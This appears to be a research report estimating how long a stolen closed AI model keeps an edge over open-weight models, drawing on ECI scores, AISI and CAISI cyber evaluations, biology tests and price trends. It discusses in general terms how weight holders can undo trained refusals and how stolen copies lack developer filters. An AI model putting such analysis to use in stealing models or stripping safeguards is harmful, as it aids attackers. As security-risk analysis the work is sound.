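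Even with a fixed index, the lag can be measured in more than one way. Models arrive in steps, so an open-weight model's score usually falls between those of two closed ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that measuring from the closed model just above underestimates the lag, while measuring from the one just below overestimates it. A third option is to measure from a smooth trend line. Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher on the ECI, and 8.4 months after GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. A straight line between those two gives a lag of 6.8 months. Trend lines, which scaling01 prefers, can hide a sudden change of pace.

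Raschka and yaroslavvb both measure the lag from a closed model that scores higher than the open one, which tends to give a shorter time than the catch-up time that matters to thieves. For someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day, the relevant figure would have been the 8.4 months until an open model matched it, because Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in between, was not free to download.

Judgements from practical use can also give a different lag. By matching GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, yaroslavvb put it 3.4 months behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* compares it with Claude Opus 4.5, which the newsletter had set as the standard for useful coding work, and puts it 6.8 months behind.

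The best benchmark for estimating a payoff window is the one closest to the work the thief wants done. A gang that wants ordinary programming done might plan on the lag of one or two months that Dborin found for coding. Open models take longer to catch up in other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in judging the progress of IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

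## How long individual closed models stayed ahead

The catch-up time that matters to a thief, that of the stolen model itself, has ranged from about ten weeks to sixteen months.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how misleading a single lag figure can be. Raschka counted it as 71 days behind when Meta published its weights on 23 July 2024. But a November 2024 Epoch AI study, reported by TIME, found that Llama had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

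The two numbers differ because they concern different closed models. The 71 days start on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, whereas the first GPT-4 came out in March 2023. No free download would have matched a copy of GPT-4 stolen on its release day for well over a year, but a copy of GPT-4o stolen on its release day would have stayed ahead for only about ten weeks. Ben Cottier, who led the 2024 study, put the lag at about a year, which is too short for GPT-4 and too long for GPT-4o.

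GPT-5's catch-up time of 8.4 months was longer than Kimi K2.6's five-month lag at release because the catch-up time also includes the 103 days between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The two numbers get closer if closed developers replace their best models faster.

### Eleven record holders

Epoch AI published the scores and release dates it used for its May 2026 estimate, so catch-up times can be calculated for individual models. The table covers closed models that set a new record on the ECI and had been passed by an open-weight model by 28 May 2026. "Lead at release" is the gap in ECI points between the closed model and the best open-weight model available on the day the closed model was released.

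| Closed model | Released | First open-weight model to score higher | Released | Months between | Lead at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | Phi-4 | 12 Dec 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
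| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 7.2 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
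| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The median closed model stayed ahead for 6.4 months. All four models released from April 2025 onwards kept their lead for at least six months, although the average lag over those years was only three or four months.

OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, and o1-mini scored slightly higher, but DeepSeek-R1 passed both. The 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 also appears in the analysis of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier, where DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same score levels as o1-preview.

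The other is Phi-4, a Microsoft model that seems an unlikely rival for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was trained with about a fortieth of the computing power of Llama 3.1 405B. But Epoch AI likewise found Phi-4 to be the best downloadable model of its time on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Using DeepSeek-V3, which came out two weeks later, instead of Phi-4 would change Claude's catch-up time from 5.7 months to 6.2.

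How long a closed model stays ahead also depends on its developer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on the ECI within five months, but more than six months after Gemini 3 Pro's release, no open-weight model with an ECI score had passed it. A thief who wanted the model for programming might still have preferred Claude, which the newsletter Interconnects used as its standard for useful coding work.

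### A long lead can be a small one

The number of months in the lead doesn't show how much better the stolen model was during that time. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 both led for more than seven months but lost their leads in very different ways.

When o1 came out in December 2024, it was 11.7 ECI points ahead of the best open-weight model. Epoch AI also found that o1 beat Phi-4 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3 cut the ECI lead to 9.7 points nine days after o1's release, and DeepSeek-R1 cut it to 3.0 on 20 January 2025. An update to DeepSeek-R1 reduced the lead to 0.6 points in May, and Qwen3-235B Thinking caught up in July. o1's catch-up time was 7.2 months, but most of its lead was gone after 34 days.

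GPT-5 started only 4.2 points ahead, but it still led by 3.5 points in December 2025 and by 1.8 points after Kimi K2.5 came out at the end of January.

One crude way to compare the two is to multiply each lead by the number of days it lasted and add up the results, as in the earlier sums of monthly advantage. The total is about 765 point-days for o1 and 813 for GPT-5, so the two were worth nearly the same to a thief who had them running on the first day. But 45 per cent of o1's total came in the first 34 days, so a thief who needed five weeks to set it up would have missed nearly half the benefit. With the same delay, a thief using GPT-5 would have missed less than a fifth.

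GPT-4's lead started at 16.6 points and shrank slowly, adding up to about 4,600 point-days, roughly six times as many as either of the other two models. No later model in the table had a lead nearly as large and as long.

### How much depends on a point or two

The catch-up times are imprecise because the scores behind them are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates o3's score at 147.3, with an error range of 144.2 to 154.3. Kimi K2.5, which ended o3's lead, has an estimated score of 148.2 and an almost identical range of 145.1 to 154.6. The ranges for GPT-5 (146.4 to 157.6) and Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) are also almost identical.

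The overlapping ranges make the comparison look somewhat less reliable than it is, because some of the uncertainty moves all the scores together. Still, a small difference in score can change a catch-up time by many months, because important open-weight models are released only occasionally.

The catch-up time for o3 depends on the score an open-weight model must reach. Qwen3-235B Thinking came within 1.5 points of o3 in July 2025, and counting that as close enough shortens the catch-up time from 9.4 months to 3.3. Requiring an open-weight model to lead by at least two points lengthens it to about twelve months, ending in April 2026. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, a shortfall of 1.5 points means that o3 could handle tasks only about a fifth longer than Qwen3 could. For many thieves, that advantage would hardly justify the trouble of running a stolen copy,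 so 3.3 months may be the more useful number.

The ten-week figure for GPT-4o depends on an even smaller difference, because Llama 3.1 405B beat it by 0.14 points. If GPT-4o had scored 0.2 points higher, its lead would have lasted 4.2 months, until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B. Cloutier and colleagues chose their own tests and models and concluded that the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. By their count, GPT-4o's lead lasted 7.5 months, three times the figure in the table. They counted DeepSeek-V3 as a match even though it scored 94.1 on their scale and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

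Revisions to an index can have the same effect. In Epoch AI's 2025 study, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. In the May 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.5 points short of GPT-4, so GPT-4's lead lasts until the release of Llama 3.1 405B.

Going by the table, the models of 2025 seem to have stayed ahead for six to nine months. The figures are too imprecise for the decimal places to be meaningful.

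### The models nobody had caught

Six later record holders are missing from the table because no open-weight model with an ECI score had passed them by 28 May 2026. They are Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, may have passed one of them, but it had no ECI score.

Leaving out closed models that no open-weight model has passed yet makes catch-up times look shorter than they are. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February 2026, so if an open-weight model had passed it by 28 May, its catch-up time would have been at most 3.7 months. A list of finished cases from 2026 can therefore include only short catch-up times, however slow open-weight developers are. A chart of these cases by the closed model's release date would show catch-up times falling towards the right-hand edge, even if open-weight developers had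 not become faster.

Survival analysis, which the RAND researchers used for secret software flaws, corrects for this by including each unfinished case and treating its length so far as a minimum. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, counts as having stayed ahead for at least 6.3 months. Including all 17 record holders this way raises the median from 6.4 months to 7.2. The correction is rough because there are few cases and they aren't independent. For example, a three-month delay at Meta in 2024 would have lengthened three of them.

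The 17-benchmark analysis avoids this problem in another way, by assigning each wait to the release date of the open-weight model that ended it. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 therefore count toward January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, rather than September 2024, when o1-preview did. On the day of DeepSeek-R1's release, anyone could see which levels it had reached and when closed models had first reached them, so no unfinished waits are missing and the result can fairly be compared with earlier years.

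This measurement shows how long ago closed models first reached the capability levels that open-weight models are reaching now. A thief needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match the stolen model, and can only assume that this wait will be about as long as the last few.

Besides the 64 days for Claude Fable 5.1, Raschka's figures from December 2026 show how long one other model, Claude Fable 5, stayed ahead. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed it on 4 November. Its lead therefore lasted 148 days, or 4.9 months, and less if a model not on his chart passed it sooner.

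Both waits are shorter than those of the four most recent models in the table. Open-weight developers may have sped up in the second half of 2026, but the change of index could also explain the difference. Two finished cases from such a recent period also favour short waits, because longer ones would not have ended yet. Claude Fable 5.2 still had no open-weight equal on 3 December.

### Public tests and private ones

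The ECI relies largely on public benchmarks, which won't include the tasks a thief needs done. It therefore matters whether open-weight models do as well on tasks their developers couldn't prepare for.

The 17-benchmark analysis is the most direct attempt to measure how long individual closed models stayed ahead. It set a series of score levels for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each level and the first open-weight model doing so. If the same two models were first at several levels of one benchmark, it counted the pair once. This produced about 110 catch-up times, each for a level of skill on one test.

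The most recent waits are about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. In both groups, the waits were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and have grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so a quirk of one or two tests is unlikely to have produced the trend, although the researchers don't regard it as proven. The table above fits their result fairly well, with longer catch-up times for o3 and its successors than for most 2024 models.

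The researchers attribute the difference between public and private tests to open-weight developers training towards the public ones. A developer can do this by leaving test questions in the training data, or by repeatedly adjusting a model and keeping whatever raises its score. The researchers suspect something similar happens to a lesser degree with private tests, because developers train on the kinds of problems that are easy to turn into tests. Large closed developers also have more business customers to learn from. The researchers therefore expect open-weight models to take even longer to catch up on real work, though they admit this is speculation.

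If they are right, public benchmarks make a stolen model appear to lose its value sooner than it does. An open-weight model that matches the stolen one on public tests may still be several months from replacing it in practice.

The longer waits on private tests have other possible explanations, though, and three of them would mean the figure of eight to ten months is too high.

*Faulty hosting.* METR and other testers don't want to send private test questions to a developer who might train on them, so they run Chinese open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to keep any data. Some of these companies run the models with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower their scores. A user who set up the same model properly would get better results, so the best open-weight model a thief could use instead of the stolen one would be better than the tests suggest.

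Few benchmarks include every important model. If nobody tested the open-weight model that would have reached a level first, the closed model's measured lead continues until a later open-weight model reaches that level. The researchers tried to discard such cases, which required judging what untested models would have scored. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to keep a result it would have dropped. Many benchmarks also test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a level early through luck.

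Replacing a missing score with another tester's result is not straightforward, because testers can get different scores for the same model. One reader of the analysis noted that US government testers had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while its official score was about 69. That gap of about six points is larger than the gap between two of the usual levels.

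Closed developers have seen questions from some private tests. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, and the organisation behind the ARC puzzles has to send its questions through the developers' own services to test closed models. If closed developers benefited from this, their models reached some levels earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured waits are too long.

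The figure for public benchmarks also has weaknesses. About 70 per cent of the scores for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came from the developers' own reports. Only three of the nine public benchmarks had a single independent tester run every model the same way. The analysis found the longest waits on reasoning benchmarks, but all three of those were private, so it can't separate a weakness in reasoning from the effect of secrecy.

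These objections make ten months look more like an upper limit than a typical value for private tests, but they don't eliminate the difference. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons are all private tests, each with a single party running every model, which leaves hosting faults as the main worry.

Epoch AI's furniture test, published in September 2026, offers a small independent check, because developers had little reason to prepare for it. It tests how well models reason about what they see, using 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If progress was steady, that lag equals about 36 percentage points, so a thief who wanted a model for this kind of work would have had a large advantage for much of that time. The sample is narrow, but the lag falls between the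 analysis's public and private figures.

### What US government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares Chinese models with American ones. This is roughly a comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, since Chinese developers have published most of the leading open-weight models.

CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found them behind the best American ones. In November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. It judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models. On the ECI, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6, slightly less than the Qwen3 model Alibaba published in July, so how the Chinese models rank depends on the tests used.

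CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is more useful here because it measures the gap in time, putting the model about eight months behind the frontier. According to Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found that V4 Pro performed near the level of GPT-5. That estimate agrees closely with the table, in which Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, passed GPT-5 after 8.4 months.

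yaroslavvb gives the same DeepSeek model a lag of only 2.2 months, because on the Artificial Analysis index it matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two results seem impossible to reconcile, but the disagreement about V4 Pro's ability may be quite small. On the ECI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is only 2.6 points better than GPT-5. It came out more than six months later, however, so a modest difference in the estimated score of V4 Pro becomes a difference of half a year in its lag.

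CAISI has an interest in finding that Chinese models are well behind, because part of its job is to help secure American leadership in AI. But Epoch AI's scores give almost the same date for an open-weight model matching GPT-5, so that interest is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap.

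## The lag in cyber and biology tests

For a group that wants to break into computers or build a biological weapon, the relevant lag is the one in that particular skill, not the average across all skills. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have measured the lag in *cyber* skills, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. In mid-2026, they found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind. There is much less evidence on biology.

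### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at cyber work when it came out.

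The first test had 70 short tasks at four skill levels: 18 for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

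The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't one of the best closed models at cyber work even then. AISI gives no lag for V4 Pro on this test, but the result implies one of at least seven months.

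Judging by the short tasks, free models took about four months to catch up with Opus 4.6. A thief who copied it on release day and took a month to set it up would have had about three months before a free model could do the same work. The window would have been longer for the network attack, because GLM-5.2 still hadn't matched Opus 4.6 there.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk. It says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also considers the network attack weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that got through it might not get through a well-defended one.

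AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each run used the same number of tokens, but V4 Pro got the least far. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. A thief running a stolen Opus 4.5 on tasks that V4 Pro can also do reliably would therefore save money only if each task cost less than $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual bills may have differed.

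### Why the long attack shows a longer lag

An obvious explanation is that small errors add up. Suppose one model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and another 94 per cent. They are hard to tell apart on a single step, but the first would complete all 32 steps in 38 per cent of runs and the second in 14 per cent.

This explains a larger gap in scores, but not a longer lag in months. If only reliability on single steps mattered, and GLM-5.2 were as reliable as Opus 4.6, the two would also get equally far through the network, and the lag would be four months on both tests. The lag can be longer on the network attack only if that test requires something the short tasks don't, and open-weight models are further behind in it.

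GLM-5.2 may have fallen short because it was worse at keeping a long plan going and recovering when an approach failed. Cloutier and colleagues say closed developers were the first to build models for long tasks with software tools. Open-weight developers may therefore have had less time to copy this ability than skill at short problems. Short problems are also easier to turn into training material. Alternatively, GLM-5.2 may have lacked the technical skill for a particular step. AISI says it can't tell which explanation is right from its records of how far each model got.

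The difference between four months and seven is also less precise than it looks. For GLM-5.2, the whole difference between short and long tasks is the gap between two consecutive Opus releases from Anthropic, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Other results also suggest a longer lag on long attacks, though. V4 Pro showed a similar difference, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks. The longer lag is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

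### The jump of April 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores, so faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the four-month lag.

By the time GLM-5.2 reached that level, the closed models had improved a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump. A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would therefore not necessarily lose its advantage after four months, even though Opus 4.6 did.

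Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the ExploitBench benchmark from 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. A model's score reflects how far it gets towards a working exploit for each flaw.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score, per cent | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0 | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | CAISI |
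| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | CAISI |

The scores come from different setups, so small differences mean little. When AISI and CAISI retested GLM-5.2 together, it scored 24 per cent instead of 21.4.

The two institutes focused mainly on Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives no lag in months but describes a large capability gap. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice Kimi K3's score, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They gained full control of the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

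Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models on the simulated network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The two best closed models did so in six and seven runs out of ten. If a thief can try many targets and needs only one success, one in ten may be enough. In that case, stealing a better model would mostly save the thief time and computing costs.

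GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put the model well behind Mythos 5 but close to the score CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

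Anthropic's tests gave similar results. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so it had a reason to emphasise the model's skill. If the result is right, an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits after four to five months, and the April jump did not extend closed models' lead in this area by much.

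The lag again appears to be greater for longer attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios, each with several dependent stages, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. The leading closed models had completed 9 out of 10 scenarios in one test and 12 out of 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. That gap suggests that four months is too short an estimate for longer attacks, though it isn't a measured lag, because GLM-5.3 may be better than GPT-5.2 was.

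Irregular also found a problem with tests that use published software. It examined successful runs from a separate test of finding flaws, and in about 80 per cent of them GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that relies on remembered code may do worse on software it has never seen. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so it isn't clear whether the effect makes the measured lag too short or too long.

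Epoch AI combines cyber tests into a separate index, the Cyber ECI. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index and had matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In June, before GLM-5.2 came out, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

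Epoch's figure of six to seven months may or may not conflict with Anthropic's test, depending on when the count starts. Counting back from the publication date in mid-October gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared, which would make the two results consistent. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives roughly February, which would make GLM-5.3 only about as good as Opus 4.6, a level that GLM-5.2 had already reached on AISI's short tasks. In that case the two results disagree, perhaps because an index covers more kinds of work than one browser benchmark.

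It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber skills than in general. Epoch's figures suggest they are, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber and an average of four months overall. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. In cyber work, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but overall it matched only GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. A thief planning an attack might reasonably expect a stolen model to lead open-weight models by four to five months on short technical tasks, and by seven or more on attacks that the model must carry out alone from start to finish.

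### How little is known about biology

SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites a TechCrunch report.

"A few months" is too vague for estimating how long a stolen model keeps its value. The comparison also covers only one open-weight model, so it can't show whether the lag in biology is growing or shrinking.

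The official tests add limited evidence. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber study. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Detailed wrong answers would therefore have scored highly.

CAISI's science exams are indirect evidence of the lag in biology. On GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, Mythos Preview 92.9 and Opus 4.8 90.9. These scores are so near the maximum that the test barely distinguishes the models. On science olympiad problems in the same subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent and the three closed models between 79 and 83. This suggests a modest gap in textbook knowledge and reasoning, but exams are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone through months of laboratory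 work.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes closer to practical work. It says that models now do better than people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. This comparison is with people, so it doesn't show how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. One guess is that if the best closed models are well past expert level, an open-weight model several months behind may be too, in which case a stolen copy might add little for a group whose main difficulty is obtaining materials or doing the physical work. Testing whether a model's biology advice works takes a laboratory and a lot of time, whereas cyber testers can run an exploit and see the result.

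### What happens when the free model doesn't refuse

One attraction of a stolen model is that the developer can't monitor or ban its users. This is an advantage over paid access, but not over open-weight models, which anyone can download and use with the same freedom.

Open-weight models are trained to refuse some requests, but these refusals rarely interfered with the 2026 tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks that AISI and CAISI set. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused occasionally, but not enough to impede AISI's testing.

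In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

The gang with the stolen model Heron can show what this does to a payoff window. Suppose its 100 jobs are now ones that Heron's developer forbids, so paid access is useless to it. The stolen copy completes 70 and the best open-weight model has the skill to complete 50. If the open-weight model refuses a share r of the jobs, the advantage of the stolen copy is

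70 − 50 × (1 − r)

The stolen copy's advantage is 20 jobs if the open-weight model refuses none, and would be 45 if it refused half. Refusals make a larger difference once an open-weight model catches up in skill. The advantage would then be zero without refusals but 35 jobs if half were refused, and the stolen copy would stay useful for as long as the refusals continued.

Trained refusals probably wouldn't restrain a stolen model for long. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse this kind of training, and Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while the model could still do most of its normal work. For a capable group, r is therefore close to zero whatever the developer intended. A less capable group might be held back for a while, but it would also struggle to steal and run a frontier model.

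Like an open model, a stolen closed model has learned to refuse some requests, so the thief has the same work to do to get past those refusals. The stolen file doesn't include the separate filters that developers place around a closed model. CAISI measured the cyber skills of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters off and the learned refusals in place, so its scores roughly reflect what a thief would have rather than what a customer can buy. With the filters on, the closed models might have refused some of the tasks and scored lower, which would have made GLM-5.2 seem closer to them in skill than it was.

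Freedom from the developer's controls is worth most in the months before an open-weight model catches up. Until then, people outside the developer can use the model's full skill only under those controls, if at all. AISI describes these months as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A thief with a working copy would have the same skill while defenders were still preparing.

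## Falling prices and the cost of running a stolen model

A thief who sells access to a stolen model can lose customers before any open-weight model matches it, because buyers care about price as well as skill. The price of a given level of AI skill has fallen fast, though estimates of the rate range from 40 per cent a year to a factor of 50 a year. The thief also has to pay for chips, and a small operator pays more per answer than a large one.

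### Price per token and price per task

Developers sell access to their models by the token. They usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so researchers combine the two into one price, typically assuming three input tokens for each output token.

To measure how fast that price falls for a fixed level of skill, Epoch AI took benchmark scores that had once been records and listed the models that reached them. From each list it picked every model that was cheaper than all the earlier ones, then fitted a trend line to the logarithms of their prices. For GPT-4's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it picked these:

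| Date | Cheapest model so far | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | 0.12 |

The trend line through these prices falls 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median for prices from January 2024 onwards is 200-fold.

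Every price after the first is for a newer model. Someone selling a stolen copy of the original GPT-4 in December 2024 would have had to compete with Phi-4 at 12 cents, at least for customers who only wanted answers to science questions.

The price per token can mislead because some models use far more tokens than others. If the price per token halves but the new model writes four times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study because they write a great deal before they answer.

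In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying its token prices by the number of tokens it used. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems, which they summarise as 5 to 10 times a year.

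There is much less evidence for programming, which is the work the gang does with the stolen model Heron. The estimated fall in price is 4.7-fold a year, but this is based on 13 data points, and the 90 per cent interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a small rise.

The newest estimate of this kind, from a September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that prices have fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

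### A slower fall across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, borrowed a method that economists use to price computers, which also get better every year. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the posted prices of many models over many months:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and δ takes a different value each month. If δ falls, the same capability has become cheaper.

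Zhu's main estimate, based on 496 models and prices from January 2025 to July 2026, is that δ fell by 0.51 a year. Since e^(−0.51) is about 0.60, prices fell 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The central estimate ranges from 29 to 59 per cent when Zhu treats errors in the capability scores differently or leaves out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data.

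The posted prices of models already on sale fell only about 7 per cent a year. Nearly all the gain to buyers came from new models that did more for a similar price. Half the index's total fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A seller with a frozen model might therefore hold a price for months and then have to cut it sharply.

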